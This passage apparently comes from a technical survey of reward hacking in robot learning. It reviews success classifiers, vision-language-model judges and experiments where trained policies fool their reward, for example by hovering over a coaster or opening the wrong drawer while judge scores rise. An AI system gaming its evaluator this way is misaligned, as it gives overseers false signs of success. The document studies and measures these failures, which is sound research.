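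In another test, a running robot triggers a simulated sensor fault if it hits the ground hard enough while moving fast. The fault adds ten times the contact force to the robot's reward and starts at a force of 400, so it adds at least 4,000 points. The robot trained with this fault did worse at the real task than one trained without it. These tests are good evidence that a learning algorithm will use an exploit it has come across, but they don't show how often ordinary rewards contain one, because the researchers added these exploits themselves.

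The best-known examples involving cleaning robots are hypothetical. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) use a "fictional robot" that cleans an office to illustrate several kinds of accident. If the robot is rewarded for an office free of messes, they write, it might disable its vision so that it finds none, or cover messes with something it can't see through. It might also hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. Skalse and colleagues' three-room cleaning robot is also a worked example, and Dharna and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides it in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

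| Story | Robot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped Lego brick | Simulated arm | Part of a sentence and a video from the researchers |
| Bicycle riding in circles | Simulated bicycle | The researchers' own paper |
| Soccer robot vibrating against the ball | Unclear | Retellings |
| Hobby robot driving in tight circles | Real | The builder's log |
| Humanoid moving on its hips | Simulated | The researchers' own account |
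| Gripper in front of the camera | Probably simulated | The team's blog post, with an animation |
| Roomba driving backwards | Real | Three sentences, without data |
| Arm acting on the wrong object | Simulated and real | Controlled experiment |
| Cleaning robot that disables its vision, covers messes or hides | None | Thought experiment |
| Tidying robot that hides clutter | None | Thought experiment |

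There seems to be no published record of a real cleaning robot that hid a mess or blocked its own view of one. The Roomba comes closest, but its reward was not based on dirt. In simulation, the nearest cases are the wiping arms that lingered on a half-clean table or kept wiping indefinitely.

Dharna and colleagues retell a video game case that resembles the textbook example of a vacuum that dumps its dirt and cleans it up again. Programs learning to play StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recovered over time. Instead of destroying these units, the programs let the shields recover and then damaged them again, until the designers closed the loophole.

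The lack of recorded cases isn't strong evidence that cleaning robots wouldn't exploit a reward, because few have been trained in a way that would let them. Household robots in 2026 learn mostly from demonstrations. Lew and colleagues' wiping policy did learn from a reward, but it trained in simulation, where it had no camera to block.

### Which failures people write down

Lists of cases grow when people send in stories. DeepMind had gathered about 60 examples from existing lists and contributions by April 2020. *Specification gaming examples in AI* received a number of new submissions after a burst of attention, according to a note about the list. The length of such a list therefore depends on publicity as well as on how often robots exploit rewards. Many cases also never reach a list. Dharna and colleagues write that such accounts mostly circulate informally, and 16 of their 26 accounts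 were newly documented.

Contributors also tend to submit the striking cases. Popov and colleagues reported three failures in one sentence, but only the flipped brick became famous. The arm's failure to stack is less funny but probably matters more to designers, because any task with several stages can have a similar dip in reward. When a robot hovers beside a handle, the engineer usually changes a reward weight and moves on without reporting the failure.

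Researchers cannot estimate how often exploits happen from lists of cases, because the lists leave out training runs without exploits. The evidence for learned reward models is little better. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, developers report their own reward models' resistance to hacking.

The survey proposes a test that could provide comparable figures. At regular points during training, researchers would score the robot's attempts twice, once with the reward model it trains on and once with a panel of models it has never trained on. Real improvement should raise both scores, so if only the first rises, the policy is probably exploiting its reward model. The test would miss an exploit that works on the whole panel, though, and *CriticHack* found that two different reward models both led the policy to act on the wrong object.

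## Success detectors trained on examples, in real-robot experiments

The positions of every crumb and mug aren't directly available to a reward function on a physical robot, so many teams train a success detector instead of writing reward terms by hand. They collect images of finished and unfinished work, train a classifier to distinguish them, and reward the robot when the classifier labels the camera image as finished. Collecting the images can take only minutes, but during training the policy tends to produce images that the classifier mislabels.

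### From photographs to a reward

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, using only camera images 84 pixels square. In its basic form, the method has four steps:

1. A person supplies photographs of the finished task. The team used 80.
2. The robot's own clumsy attempts supply images of failure.
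3. The software trains a classifier that takes an image and returns p, the probability that it shows a finished task.
4. The robot practises, and at each step its reward is the logarithm of p.

The reward is the natural logarithm of p, the classifier's estimated probability that the task is finished. This gives a penalty that shrinks as the scene looks more finished: −4.6 when p is 0.01, −0.7 when p is 0.5, and almost 0 when p is 0.99. If p rises gradually as the mug nears the coaster, the classifier works as a dense reward. A neural network's output often jumps abruptly between "no" and "yes", so the team also trained the classifier on blends of two images, with a target of 0.7 for a blend of 70% finished image and 30% unfinished image.

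A classifier can accept several different outcomes as success. In another of the team's tasks, the arm had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. The photographs showed books in different slots, and the trained arm usually chose the nearest one. A single goal photograph would have sent it to the same slot every time.

A third task was to drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles. The team also tried a hand-written reward based on the distance from the gripper to its goal position. The gripper went straight there but didn't drape the cloth over the box.

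### Why training finds the classifier's mistakes

A classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of images, which may not be what the designer intended. In every photograph of a finished mug task, the mug hides most of the coaster. The classifier might therefore learn that a hidden coaster means success, and mistake an arm parked above the coaster for a finished task.

Training steers a policy towards such mistakes, as in the earlier example of a learned reward that was right on 999 scenes in 1,000 but rewarded the robot for covering a stain. The mug task ran for about 6,200 steps, and an untrained arm might hide the coaster in only a few of them. If the mug hasn't yet reached the coaster by chance, those few steps have the highest rewards in the data, and the arm soon learns to stay above the coaster in every attempt.

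Singh and colleagues tested a classifier that they trained once and did not update afterward. The policies trained with it failed all 10 trials on each of the three real-robot tasks.

Adding failure images helps only if they show the kinds of failure the robot produces. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, that a success detector can reject only the failed endings that its negative examples cover. Some of these are hard to anticipate. Few people would think to photograph an arm parked above a coaster before seeing a robot do it.

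The usual fix is to collect failure images from the policy as it trains. Someone labels the image of the parked arm as a failure, the software retrains the classifier, and parking the arm no longer earns a high reward. The policy then shifts to whichever other state scores highest, perhaps a mug lying on its side across the coaster, and that image becomes a failure example too. Each round removes one kind of false positive, until the real finished state scores higher than anything else the robot can easily reach. Training may end before this happens.

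### VICE: every image from the policy counts as a failure

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), which automatically adds everything the policy encounters to the failure examples and keeps retraining the success classifier, so nobody has to label anything during training.

This sounds self-defeating, because the method also labels real successes as failures once the robot starts to succeed. A simplified calculation shows why it can still work. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy images. If one kind of image makes up a share a of the success examples and a share b of the policy's images, the most accurate output for it is

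a / (a + b)

The parked arm never appears among the success examples, so a is 0 and the output falls to 0. Suppose every success example shows the mug on the coaster. If a tenth of the policy's images also show this, the output is 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. Even if all of them do, the output is 0.5, so success still scores higher than the parked arm.

The formula also gives a = 0 when the robot finishes the task in a way that none of the examples show, so the classifier learns to reject a real success. VICE therefore needs many examples, and the simulated tasks in the 2018 paper used between 500 and 10,000.

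In one of those tasks, an arm pushed a cylinder towards a target. The cylinder ended up about 0.1 units from the target with VICE and 0.25 with a classifier trained once. An exact yes-or-no signal did worse than VICE, at 0.17, probably because VICE's score rises on the way to the goal. These distances are averages over five runs, and the paper includes no real-robot experiments.

Fu and colleagues also let the designer choose whether success should happen at least once, as in wiping up a spill, or at every step, as in keeping a kitchen clean all day. They use a robot vacuum to explain why a learned probability is useful. The robot cannot directly observe whether a room is clean, so it has to estimate this from what it senses.

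### Asking a person about the highest-scoring image

Singh and colleagues added a small amount of human labelling. Every 250 or 500 steps, the software showed a person the image the classifier had scored highest since the last query, and the person marked whether it showed success. The team also tried the standard approach of labelling the images the classifier was least sure of, but this worked poorly. They wanted to catch false positives, which always have high scores.

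"End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering" combines VICE with questions that ask a person whether an image shows success. VICE already treats every policy image as a failure, so a "no" adds nothing, but a "yes" adds a new success example and makes up for the small number of photographs provided at the start. The table shows success rates on the real robot over 10 trials each.

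| Task | Classifier trained once | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions | Questions asked | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 25 | 1.5 hours |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 | 4 hours |
| Book onto shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 75 | 3 hours |

The zeros in the first column are good evidence that an unrepaired classifier is a poor reward, since they occurred on three quite different tasks. The differences between the middle columns are less certain and may be partly luck, because when the team trained each method five times in simulation, questions alone and VICE alone succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

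### SERL and HIL-SERL

By 2024, training on real robots had become much faster. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) released *SERL*, a free software package for training robot arms from camera images. It supports hand-written rewards, a fixed classifier and VICE. They tested it on three tasks, starting each with 20 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm.

Two of the tasks, pressing a cable into a clip and moving an object between bins, used a classifier as the reward. The third, inserting a component into a circuit board, used the position of the gripper, because the gripper holds the component rigidly. Training took 31 minutes for the cable, 105 for the object and 20 for the circuit board, and all three policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials. Policies trained to copy 100 demonstrations did much worse, succeeding about a tenth as often on the circuit board.

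The object task took longer because the robot learned two policies. One moved the object to the other bin and the second moved it back, so nobody had to reset the scene between attempts.

HIL-SERL added a person who watches the training and takes over with a handheld controller when the robot gets stuck. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. To train a success classifier for each task, they typically steer the arm through about ten attempts, collecting 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure in around five minutes. If necessary, they then add images that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for each use of the gripper in tasks that involve grasping.

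A classifier with 95% accuracy can still produce frequent false positives. With five failure images for every success image, a classifier that rejected everything would be 83% accurate. If 60 of 1,200 images were misclassified and all of them were false positives, the classifier would label 6% of the failure images as successes. A ten-second attempt yields about 120 images, so most attempts could include at least one false positive.

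The policies still learned the real tasks, probably in part because of the human help. Demonstrations and corrections lead the robot to real successes early, before it has had much time to discover false ones. In tests on three tasks, policies trained without demonstrations or corrections never succeeded. Policies trained with 200 demonstrations but no corrections succeeded in 48% of trials at inserting a memory card, 0% at assembling a car dashboard, and 100% at flipping an object in a pan.

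With both kinds of help, HIL-SERL succeeded 100 times out of 100 on 12 skills, including fitting a timing belt around pulleys and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Policies that imitated people, in most cases with a similar amount of human help, averaged 49.7% success. The policies trained with rewards were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds against 9.6. Luo and colleagues attribute the speed to the discount factor.

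Short corrections from human operators worked best, and the operators gave fewer of them as the policy improved, until it needed none. The team warns against long interventions that guide the robot all the way to success, because the algorithm then overestimates how well the robot is doing.

### After HIL-SERL

Most of the newer systems begin with a large pretrained policy. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists two that build on human help during training: ConRFT, which combines imitation with learning from rewards, and HAPO, which uses a person's interventions to steer a pretrained model away from bad movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* criticises this line of work for using reinforcement learning for the whole task and not explicitly handling changes in what the camera sees. EXPO-FT, described earlier, also tunes pretrained models.

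In Physical Intelligence's RECAP method, which produced the π\*₀.₆ model, people label every practice attempt as a success or a failure, instead of a classifier. The reward is the time penalty described earlier plus the large penalty for failure. To measure success rates, Amin and colleagues had raters score several aspects of quality, then combined the scores into one label.

A single success-or-failure label for a whole attempt doesn't show which movements were good. In its own account, *π\*₀.₆* (2025), Physical Intelligence describes a robot that can't fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle much earlier. The paper's method, RECAP, therefore trains a second network, called a value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success.

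Suppose the value function predicts 300 remaining steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 220. The estimate fell by 80 in 50 steps, so that stretch went 30 steps better than expected. If the second prediction is 290, the stretch went 40 steps worse than expected. The software marks each stretch as positive or negative and trains the policy on all of them, with the mark as an extra input. It automatically marks human corrections as positive. When the trained policy runs on the robot, the mark is always set to positive.

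| Task | What counted as success | Practice attempts | Change from practice on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds, no corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | More than twice as many successes per hour |
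| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds, with no spill or dropped holder | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | More than twice as many successes per hour |
| Cardboard box | Folded, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Twice as many successes per hour |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The two accounts differ on how much of that came from practice. Physical Intelligence reports that the success rate for espresso more than doubled, which would put the starting rate below 50%. According to the paper's summary, failures roughly halved on the hardest tasks, which would mean a starting rate of about 80% for a task that reached 90%.

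The definition of success also changed what the robot learned. In one experiment, a T-shirt counted as folded only if the collar ended up centred and facing upwards, and each attempt started from a position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this came from practice alone, without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it isn't clear how much practice alone achieved.

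People are harder to fool than a small classifier, though they can judge only what they look for. The espresso policy also wipes the machine with a cloth after making a drink, but the test didn't include this step, so RECAP's results don't show how clean the machine was.

### Clearing a room with ReLMM

Orbik, Sun and colleagues (2023) built ReLMM, a system with which a mobile robot learned to pick up objects scattered around a room while it worked (*Fully autonomous real-world reinforcement learning with applications to mobile manipulation*).

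The robot concentrated on learning to grasp before it learned to move around the room. This produced a model that estimates whether a grasp would succeed from the robot's current position. The team used the estimate to train navigation, so the robot learned to skip areas with nothing to pick up. With the estimate, the software could also credit the navigation policy for bringing an object within reach, even if the grasp then failed.

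The team compared ReLMM with a hand-written controller that looked for objects by colour and drove to the nearest one. That controller did very well on balled-up white socks but was distracted by a white pattern on a carpet. ReLMM started out worse but eventually collected objects faster.

A grasp is convenient to reward because a robot can often check it without a person, for example by testing whether its gripper is holding something. But grasping is only part of tidying a room. The reward is the same for picking up a dirty sock as for picking up a jigsaw piece that someone has laid out on purpose. It also doesn't depend on where the object ends up, whereas BEHAVIOR's toy task requires all the toys to be in one bookcase. Even when nothing is left to grasp, the floor can still be covered in sand or a chair can be lying on its side.

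### What a detector for wiping would need

None of these systems used a trained detector to teach a robot to remove dirt. The closest tasks were draping a cloth, clearing a floor and wiping an espresso machine. *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL* (2024) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to stand a dustpan upright, but its reward was a hand-written check of the handle's height. That check is enough because the handle is high when the dustpan is upright.

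A clean table is harder to recognise because a crumb can be smaller than a pixel. HIL-SERL shrinks each camera image to 128 × 128 pixels. If the image covers a table one metre wide, each pixel is about 8 millimetres across, and a 2-millimetre crumb fills a sixteenth of its area. A designer could crop the image to a small patch, as the HIL-SERL team does for its own tasks, but the robot would then need to move the camera over the whole table to check it.

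Some facts can't be seen in a single image, whatever its resolution. Zhang and colleagues point out that scenes that look alike can mean different things depending on what happened before. For example, a table can look the same whether the robot collected the crumbs or pushed them onto the floor. To tell the difference, the detector would need a second camera aimed at the floor or video of the whole attempt.

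Wiping is also awkward to reset, because someone has to make the table dirty again after each successful attempt. SERL's approach of training a second policy to undo the task would mean teaching a robot to spill crumbs. The crumbs would have to vary, or the first policy would learn to clean only one kind of mess.

### What each approach costs

| Method | Prepared beforehand | Human work during training | Robot time per task |
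|---|---|---|---|
| VICE with questions | 80 photographs | 25 to 75 yes-or-no answers | 1.5 to 4 hours |
| SERL | 20 demonstrations, plus classifier images for two of three tasks | No corrections | 20 to 105 minutes |
| HIL-SERL | About 1,200 classifier images and usually 20 to 30 demonstrations | Supervision, with corrections on most tasks, and some manual resets | 1 to 6 hours |
| RECAP, espresso only | Task demonstrations, after general training on tens of thousands of hours of them | 843 labelled attempts, 429 of them with corrections, and resets | Up to about 47 hours |

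The RECAP figure for robot time assumes that every attempt lasted the full 200 seconds the test allowed, and it leaves out resets. The tasks also differ too much for a ranking, since making an espresso involves several tools and a hot drink, while pushing a mug involves one short movement.

For some methods, the number of labels understates the human time required. Answering 25 questions takes a few minutes, but HIL-SERL needs a skilled operator beside the robot for much of the training. Training its 12 skills took just under 24 hours in total, or about two hours each. That is acceptable for a factory station that repeats one job all year, but at the same rate, a household that wanted 50 chores would need 100 hours of supervised practice, possibly in its own kitchen.

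### What a perfect score in one laboratory can show

A policy that fails a quarter of the time still scores 10 out of 10 in about one test in 18. With 100 trials, even a policy that fails only 3% of the time gets a perfect score in about one test in 21, so the results for SERL and HIL-SERL are strong evidence of a success rate of around 97% or higher under the test conditions.

Those conditions were close to the training conditions. The arm, cameras and objects were mostly the same, and the starting positions varied within a small area, such as a square 10 centimetres wide for SERL's circuit board. Luo and colleagues also moved the target and forced the gripper open during HIL-SERL trials. The policies recovered, but the researchers report these tests as videos, without counts. Nobody in these studies trained a detector in one kitchen and tested it in another, where a different tabletop or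 evening light could change what "finished" looks like.

If the classifier that supplied the reward also judged whether trials succeeded, its false positives would count as successes. The zeros for Singh and colleagues' fixed classifier show that their test did not rely on that classifier.

Repeating a method in another laboratory is better evidence than running more trials in the original one. Researchers at the University of Washington used SERL to put a peg into a hole. Setup took less than three hours and training took 19 minutes, and they succeeded in all 100 trials. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026) adapted the public HIL-SERL code to a different make of arm, as a baseline for its own method on five tasks. Both cases show that another laboratory can use the training method, but each laboratory trained new policies on its own robot, so neither case tests whether a finished policy or detector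 works in a new place.

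## Vision-language models as judges of task completion

A success detector trained for one job, like those in HIL-SERL, needs new images for every new job, but a vision-language model could judge any job an engineer can describe. The engineer gives it a video of an attempt and a written instruction, such as "wipe the table", and it returns a score. Some teams prompt a general-purpose model to do this. Others first train a model further on robot videos, as with Robometer and RoboReward.

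### What the scores mean

Liang and colleagues sorted 114 of these models by what each one outputs. Some estimate whether the task is done, some how far along it is, and some how much time it still needs. Others compare two attempts. Robometer returns a progress estimate, a probability of success and a preference between two videos.

These differences matter when a score is used as a reward. Suppose a robot has wiped half a table after 20 seconds. A success model might return 0.02, a progress model 50%, and a model of the time remaining 20 seconds. A robot working half as fast should get the same success and progress scores at the halfway point, but a time estimate of 40 seconds. Rewarding a short time remaining would therefore favour a fast robot over a slow one whose table is equally clean.

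### Teaching a model what failure looks like

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained an open vision-language model to grade whole attempts from 1 to 5:

- 1: nothing relevant to the goal has changed
- 2: there is a small change, but not enough
- 3: there is good progress, but the robot missed a major requirement or several smaller ones
- 4: the robot missed a single minor requirement
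- 5: the robot met every requirement

They chose grades over a yes-or-no label after a test on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's success signal, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no score did much worse.

Large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them sees few failures. The team made failures out of the successes. They kept a video and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short and kept the instruction, which produced half-finished attempts. These additions reduced the average error of the smaller of their two models from 1.45 grades to 0.85 on a test set of 2,831 attempts.

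The larger model had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, at 0.67 grades. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, came eleventh with 0.91. The competing models date from 2025 or earlier.

An average error is a poor guide to which mistakes a model makes. A model that was one grade off on two of every three attempts would have an average error of 0.67, and so would one that graded five of every six attempts correctly but gave full marks to a complete failure on the sixth. The second model would be far more dangerous as a reward, because training would favour whatever the robot did in the failed attempt.

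Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made some mistakes of this kind. Lee and colleagues show three examples from a real robot arm:

| Instruction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the drawer out | The gripper slumped beside the handle and the drawer stayed closed | 5 |
| Pull the drawer out | The drawer opened | 2 |
| Move the toy monkey onto the yellow towel | The gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel | 5 |

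The team then asked the model to describe each video in detail. It identified the objects well, down to the label on a can of green beans in the background. But its description of the first video included a grasp and a pull that never happened. Its description of the second ended with the gripper about to take hold of the handle. For the third, it described the gripper lowering the monkey onto the towel. In the first and third cases, the model seems to have filled in the usual ending. The team picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

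### Tests on 1,117 real videos

The benchmark that Liang and colleagues published with their survey in November 2026 tests newer models and more kinds of mistake. It has 1,117 videos of five kinds of robot attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are real. People marked the moments when part of a task was completed or undone, and labelled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task.

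The team looked for four situations in which a judge could easily go wrong:

- The robot makes the right movements without the right effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- The robot handles the wrong object or puts the right one in the wrong place.
- The robot achieves something and then undoes it.
- The camera can't see the part of the scene that matters.

They tested 27 evaluators, of which 19 were specialised reward models and seven were general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other was Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers.

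The best evaluators were good at comparing finished attempts. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored several attempts at the same task, it gave the most complete attempt its highest score at least three-quarters of the time, while picking at random would have worked less than half the time. This can help engineers choose good attempts for a robot to imitate.

Step-by-step scores were much less reliable. The team compared each evaluator's second-by-second scores with the labelled state of the task. Progress rose in 90% of the steps where it changed, so the informative cases are those where it fell, such as when the robot drops something.

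| Evaluator | Falls in progress that it caught | Falls it reported that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two frames at a time | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown the whole video | 24% | 70% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B version) | 52% | 16% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (4B version) | 4% | 21% |

RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most changes. Robo-Dopamine caught about half of the falls, but five out of six falls it reported were false. The way the question is asked also affects the results. GPT-6.1 Sol caught more falls when it compared two frames, but raised fewer false alarms when it was given the whole video.

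Researchers often test a progress model by checking whether its score rises during a successful video. A control that ignored the video and returned only the elapsed time scored a perfect 1.0 on this test, higher than every evaluator. RoboReward also did well, scoring 0.81, although it detected almost no falls. In videos where the robot lost progress or didn't finish, the scores of nearly two-thirds of the evaluators usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

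In one video, a robot puts books back on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over at 19.6 seconds. Of the nine evaluators the team plotted, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two others ended with a higher score than before the fall.

A wrong placement was harder to catch than a drop. A dropped cup looks like a setback whatever the instruction was, but a cup placed neatly on the wrong shelf looks like progress unless you check the instruction. The general-purpose models were hardly more likely to report a decline in progress after a wrong placement than at any other time.

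More than a third of the single camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence. Hiding the important part of the scene made nearly every evaluator less accurate, and none had an output for insufficient evidence. When a view showed nothing of the task, most evaluators that compared pairs of frames still reported progress.

Extra cameras helped the models designed to take several views. All five models tested this way did better with a poor view plus two others than with one good view alone. But their judgments also depended on which camera came first in the input, so adding cameras doesn't make the score independent of camera placement.

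The team deliberately collected difficult cases, so the results don't show how often a judge would be wrong in ordinary use. But a robot in training doesn't behave ordinarily either, because it shifts towards whatever behaviour scores well. The team therefore argues that choosing between finished attempts requires the least reliability from a judge, and training a policy on its score requires the most.

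### When the judge's score rises and the robot still fails

Lee and colleagues trained a real arm on two of the tasks above with three sources of reward: a person who labelled each attempt, RoboReward, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations and practised for 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps per attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

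| Reward from | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward came closer to the person than Gemini did on both tasks. With 20 trials, the difference between 50% and 75% is only five successes and could be luck, but the difference between RoboReward and Gemini on the monkey task is harder to explain by luck.

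Training can also fail completely while the reward goes up. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a reward based on a vision-language model's yes-or-no output on whether the task was done. The output was often yes too early, for instance while the arm was still picking up the nut. Over five training runs, the arm collected more and more of this reward but never completed the task.

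The team's remedy, called Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training starts. They take three to ten demonstrations and cut each one at every step, so that each demonstration yields many clips of unfinished work and some of finished work. A second vision-language model sees examples that the judge got wrong and proposes a clearer instruction. The software keeps the new instruction if it improves this score:

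share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The weight is small because false positives do much more harm. But this also means that an instruction that made the judge reject every clip would score 1.00, the same as one that made it reject 99% of unfinished clips and accept every finished one. The team found that the search rarely recovered once it reached an instruction to reject everything, so they ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

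Policies trained with the rewritten instructions consistently outperformed those trained with other vision-language judges, and the method also worked on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot. The clips all come from successful demonstrations, though. A judge trained on them would learn to reject a half-wiped table, but probably not a table with a cloth left over the stain, since no demonstrator would do that.

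### Fooled judges and unhelpful ones

A judge can also fail by being too cautious. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two problems by plotting the progress a judge reported against the robot's actual progress. If reported progress was high and actual progress was low, the paper called it reward hacking. If both were low, the reward was too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

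At each step, the vision-language model SOLE-R1 briefly describes what has changed since the previous image, then scores the robot's progress from −100 to 100. Its developers used these scores to train robots on 40 tasks, 34 in simulation and six on real robots. The robots started with random movements and had no demonstrations or other reward. They reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, compared with seven with GPT-5 and five with Gemini.

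GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mostly because the robots learned to fool them. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from a weak reward. The team also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the judges' errors by main cause:

| Main cause of error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
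| Couldn't tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit because the scene resembled the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

These are shares of each judge's errors, so they don't show which judge made the most errors. The sample is small, and the people sorting the errors had built one of the judges. Still, the pattern fits the training results. The other models sometimes mistook a blocked view for a lifted object, or a gripper near an object for a grasp, and a robot can learn to produce both situations.

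SOLE-R1's caution came from its training data and its written reasoning. When it was trained only on videos of near-expert behaviour, some of them partly reversed, it rewarded robots for tasks they had not completed much more often. When it was trained without the written reasoning, its rewards became flatter and robots learned less.

A cautious judge can make learning harder. If a robot nearly grasps a cup but the camera can't confirm the grasp, SOLE-R1 gives little reward, so training does less to reinforce the attempt. Sparse rewards cause the same problem. Too much caution is still usually better than too little, because an engineer can see that a robot isn't learning, whereas a judge that rewards failed attempts produces a rising reward curve.

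### Opening the wrong drawer

The hardest of these cases to notice is the drawer task in *CriticHack*, where success and wrong-object attempts rose together. The simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet when the drawer above it was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 millimetres open. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if it failed and the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

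The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it for 5,040 attempts on each of several rewards. Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt. For comparison, other runs used the simulator's own completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer is open. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

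| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (8B version) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer increased both outcomes in all five runs and in three more runs on a second machine. The starting policy, layout and learning algorithm were the same as for the completion signal, so the difference comes from the reward.

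A stricter threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. Robometer's developers recommend ending an attempt when the model's predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a collection of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of the successes. Wrong-drawer failures also passed more often than successes at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. Training with the developers' full recipe raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points.

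The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real arm in front of a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row in the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training with Robometer, the real arm opened the wrong drawer 29 times and the right one 21 times. The difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Their success rates were too close to tell apart.

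### Why the accuracy score looked good

Before training, Robometer passed the usual test of a reward model, AUROC, with a score of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect judge gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts in which the arm opened neither drawer far enough to count, and these are easy to recognise. Robometer got .914 on them. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures it got .539, which is hardly better than guessing. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

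0.83 × .914 + 0.17 × .539 = .850

The theorem by Fluri and colleagues allows for this, since the average error can be small even when the error is large on the behaviour that training favours.

The researchers also scored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's scores fell to almost zero. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged .747, higher than the .602 for attempts that opened the top one. Its scores reflected the kind of task in the instruction, but not which drawer it named. RoboReward had the same weakness, even though its developers had trained it on videos with changed instructions. Many of those changes asked for a different task altogether, which is easier to recognise than the same task on a neighbouring object.

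Lee and colleagues had found in simulation that more accurate reward models led to policies that succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.83. The drawer results don't contradict this, because the correlation covers only success rates.

### A rule for predicting which failure grows

When training uses the safeguard of penalizing a policy for straying from its starting point, the best policy has a simple form. Each kind of attempt becomes more or less frequent according to its score r:

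new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(r/β)

Here β sets how strongly the safeguard restricts the policy. If β is large, this gives the earlier rule that an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher on average than the attempts it can replace.

| Outcome under the starting policy | Share of attempts | Average Robometer score |
|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | .64 |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | .61 |
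| Neither | 69% | about .18 |
| All attempts | 100% | .32 |

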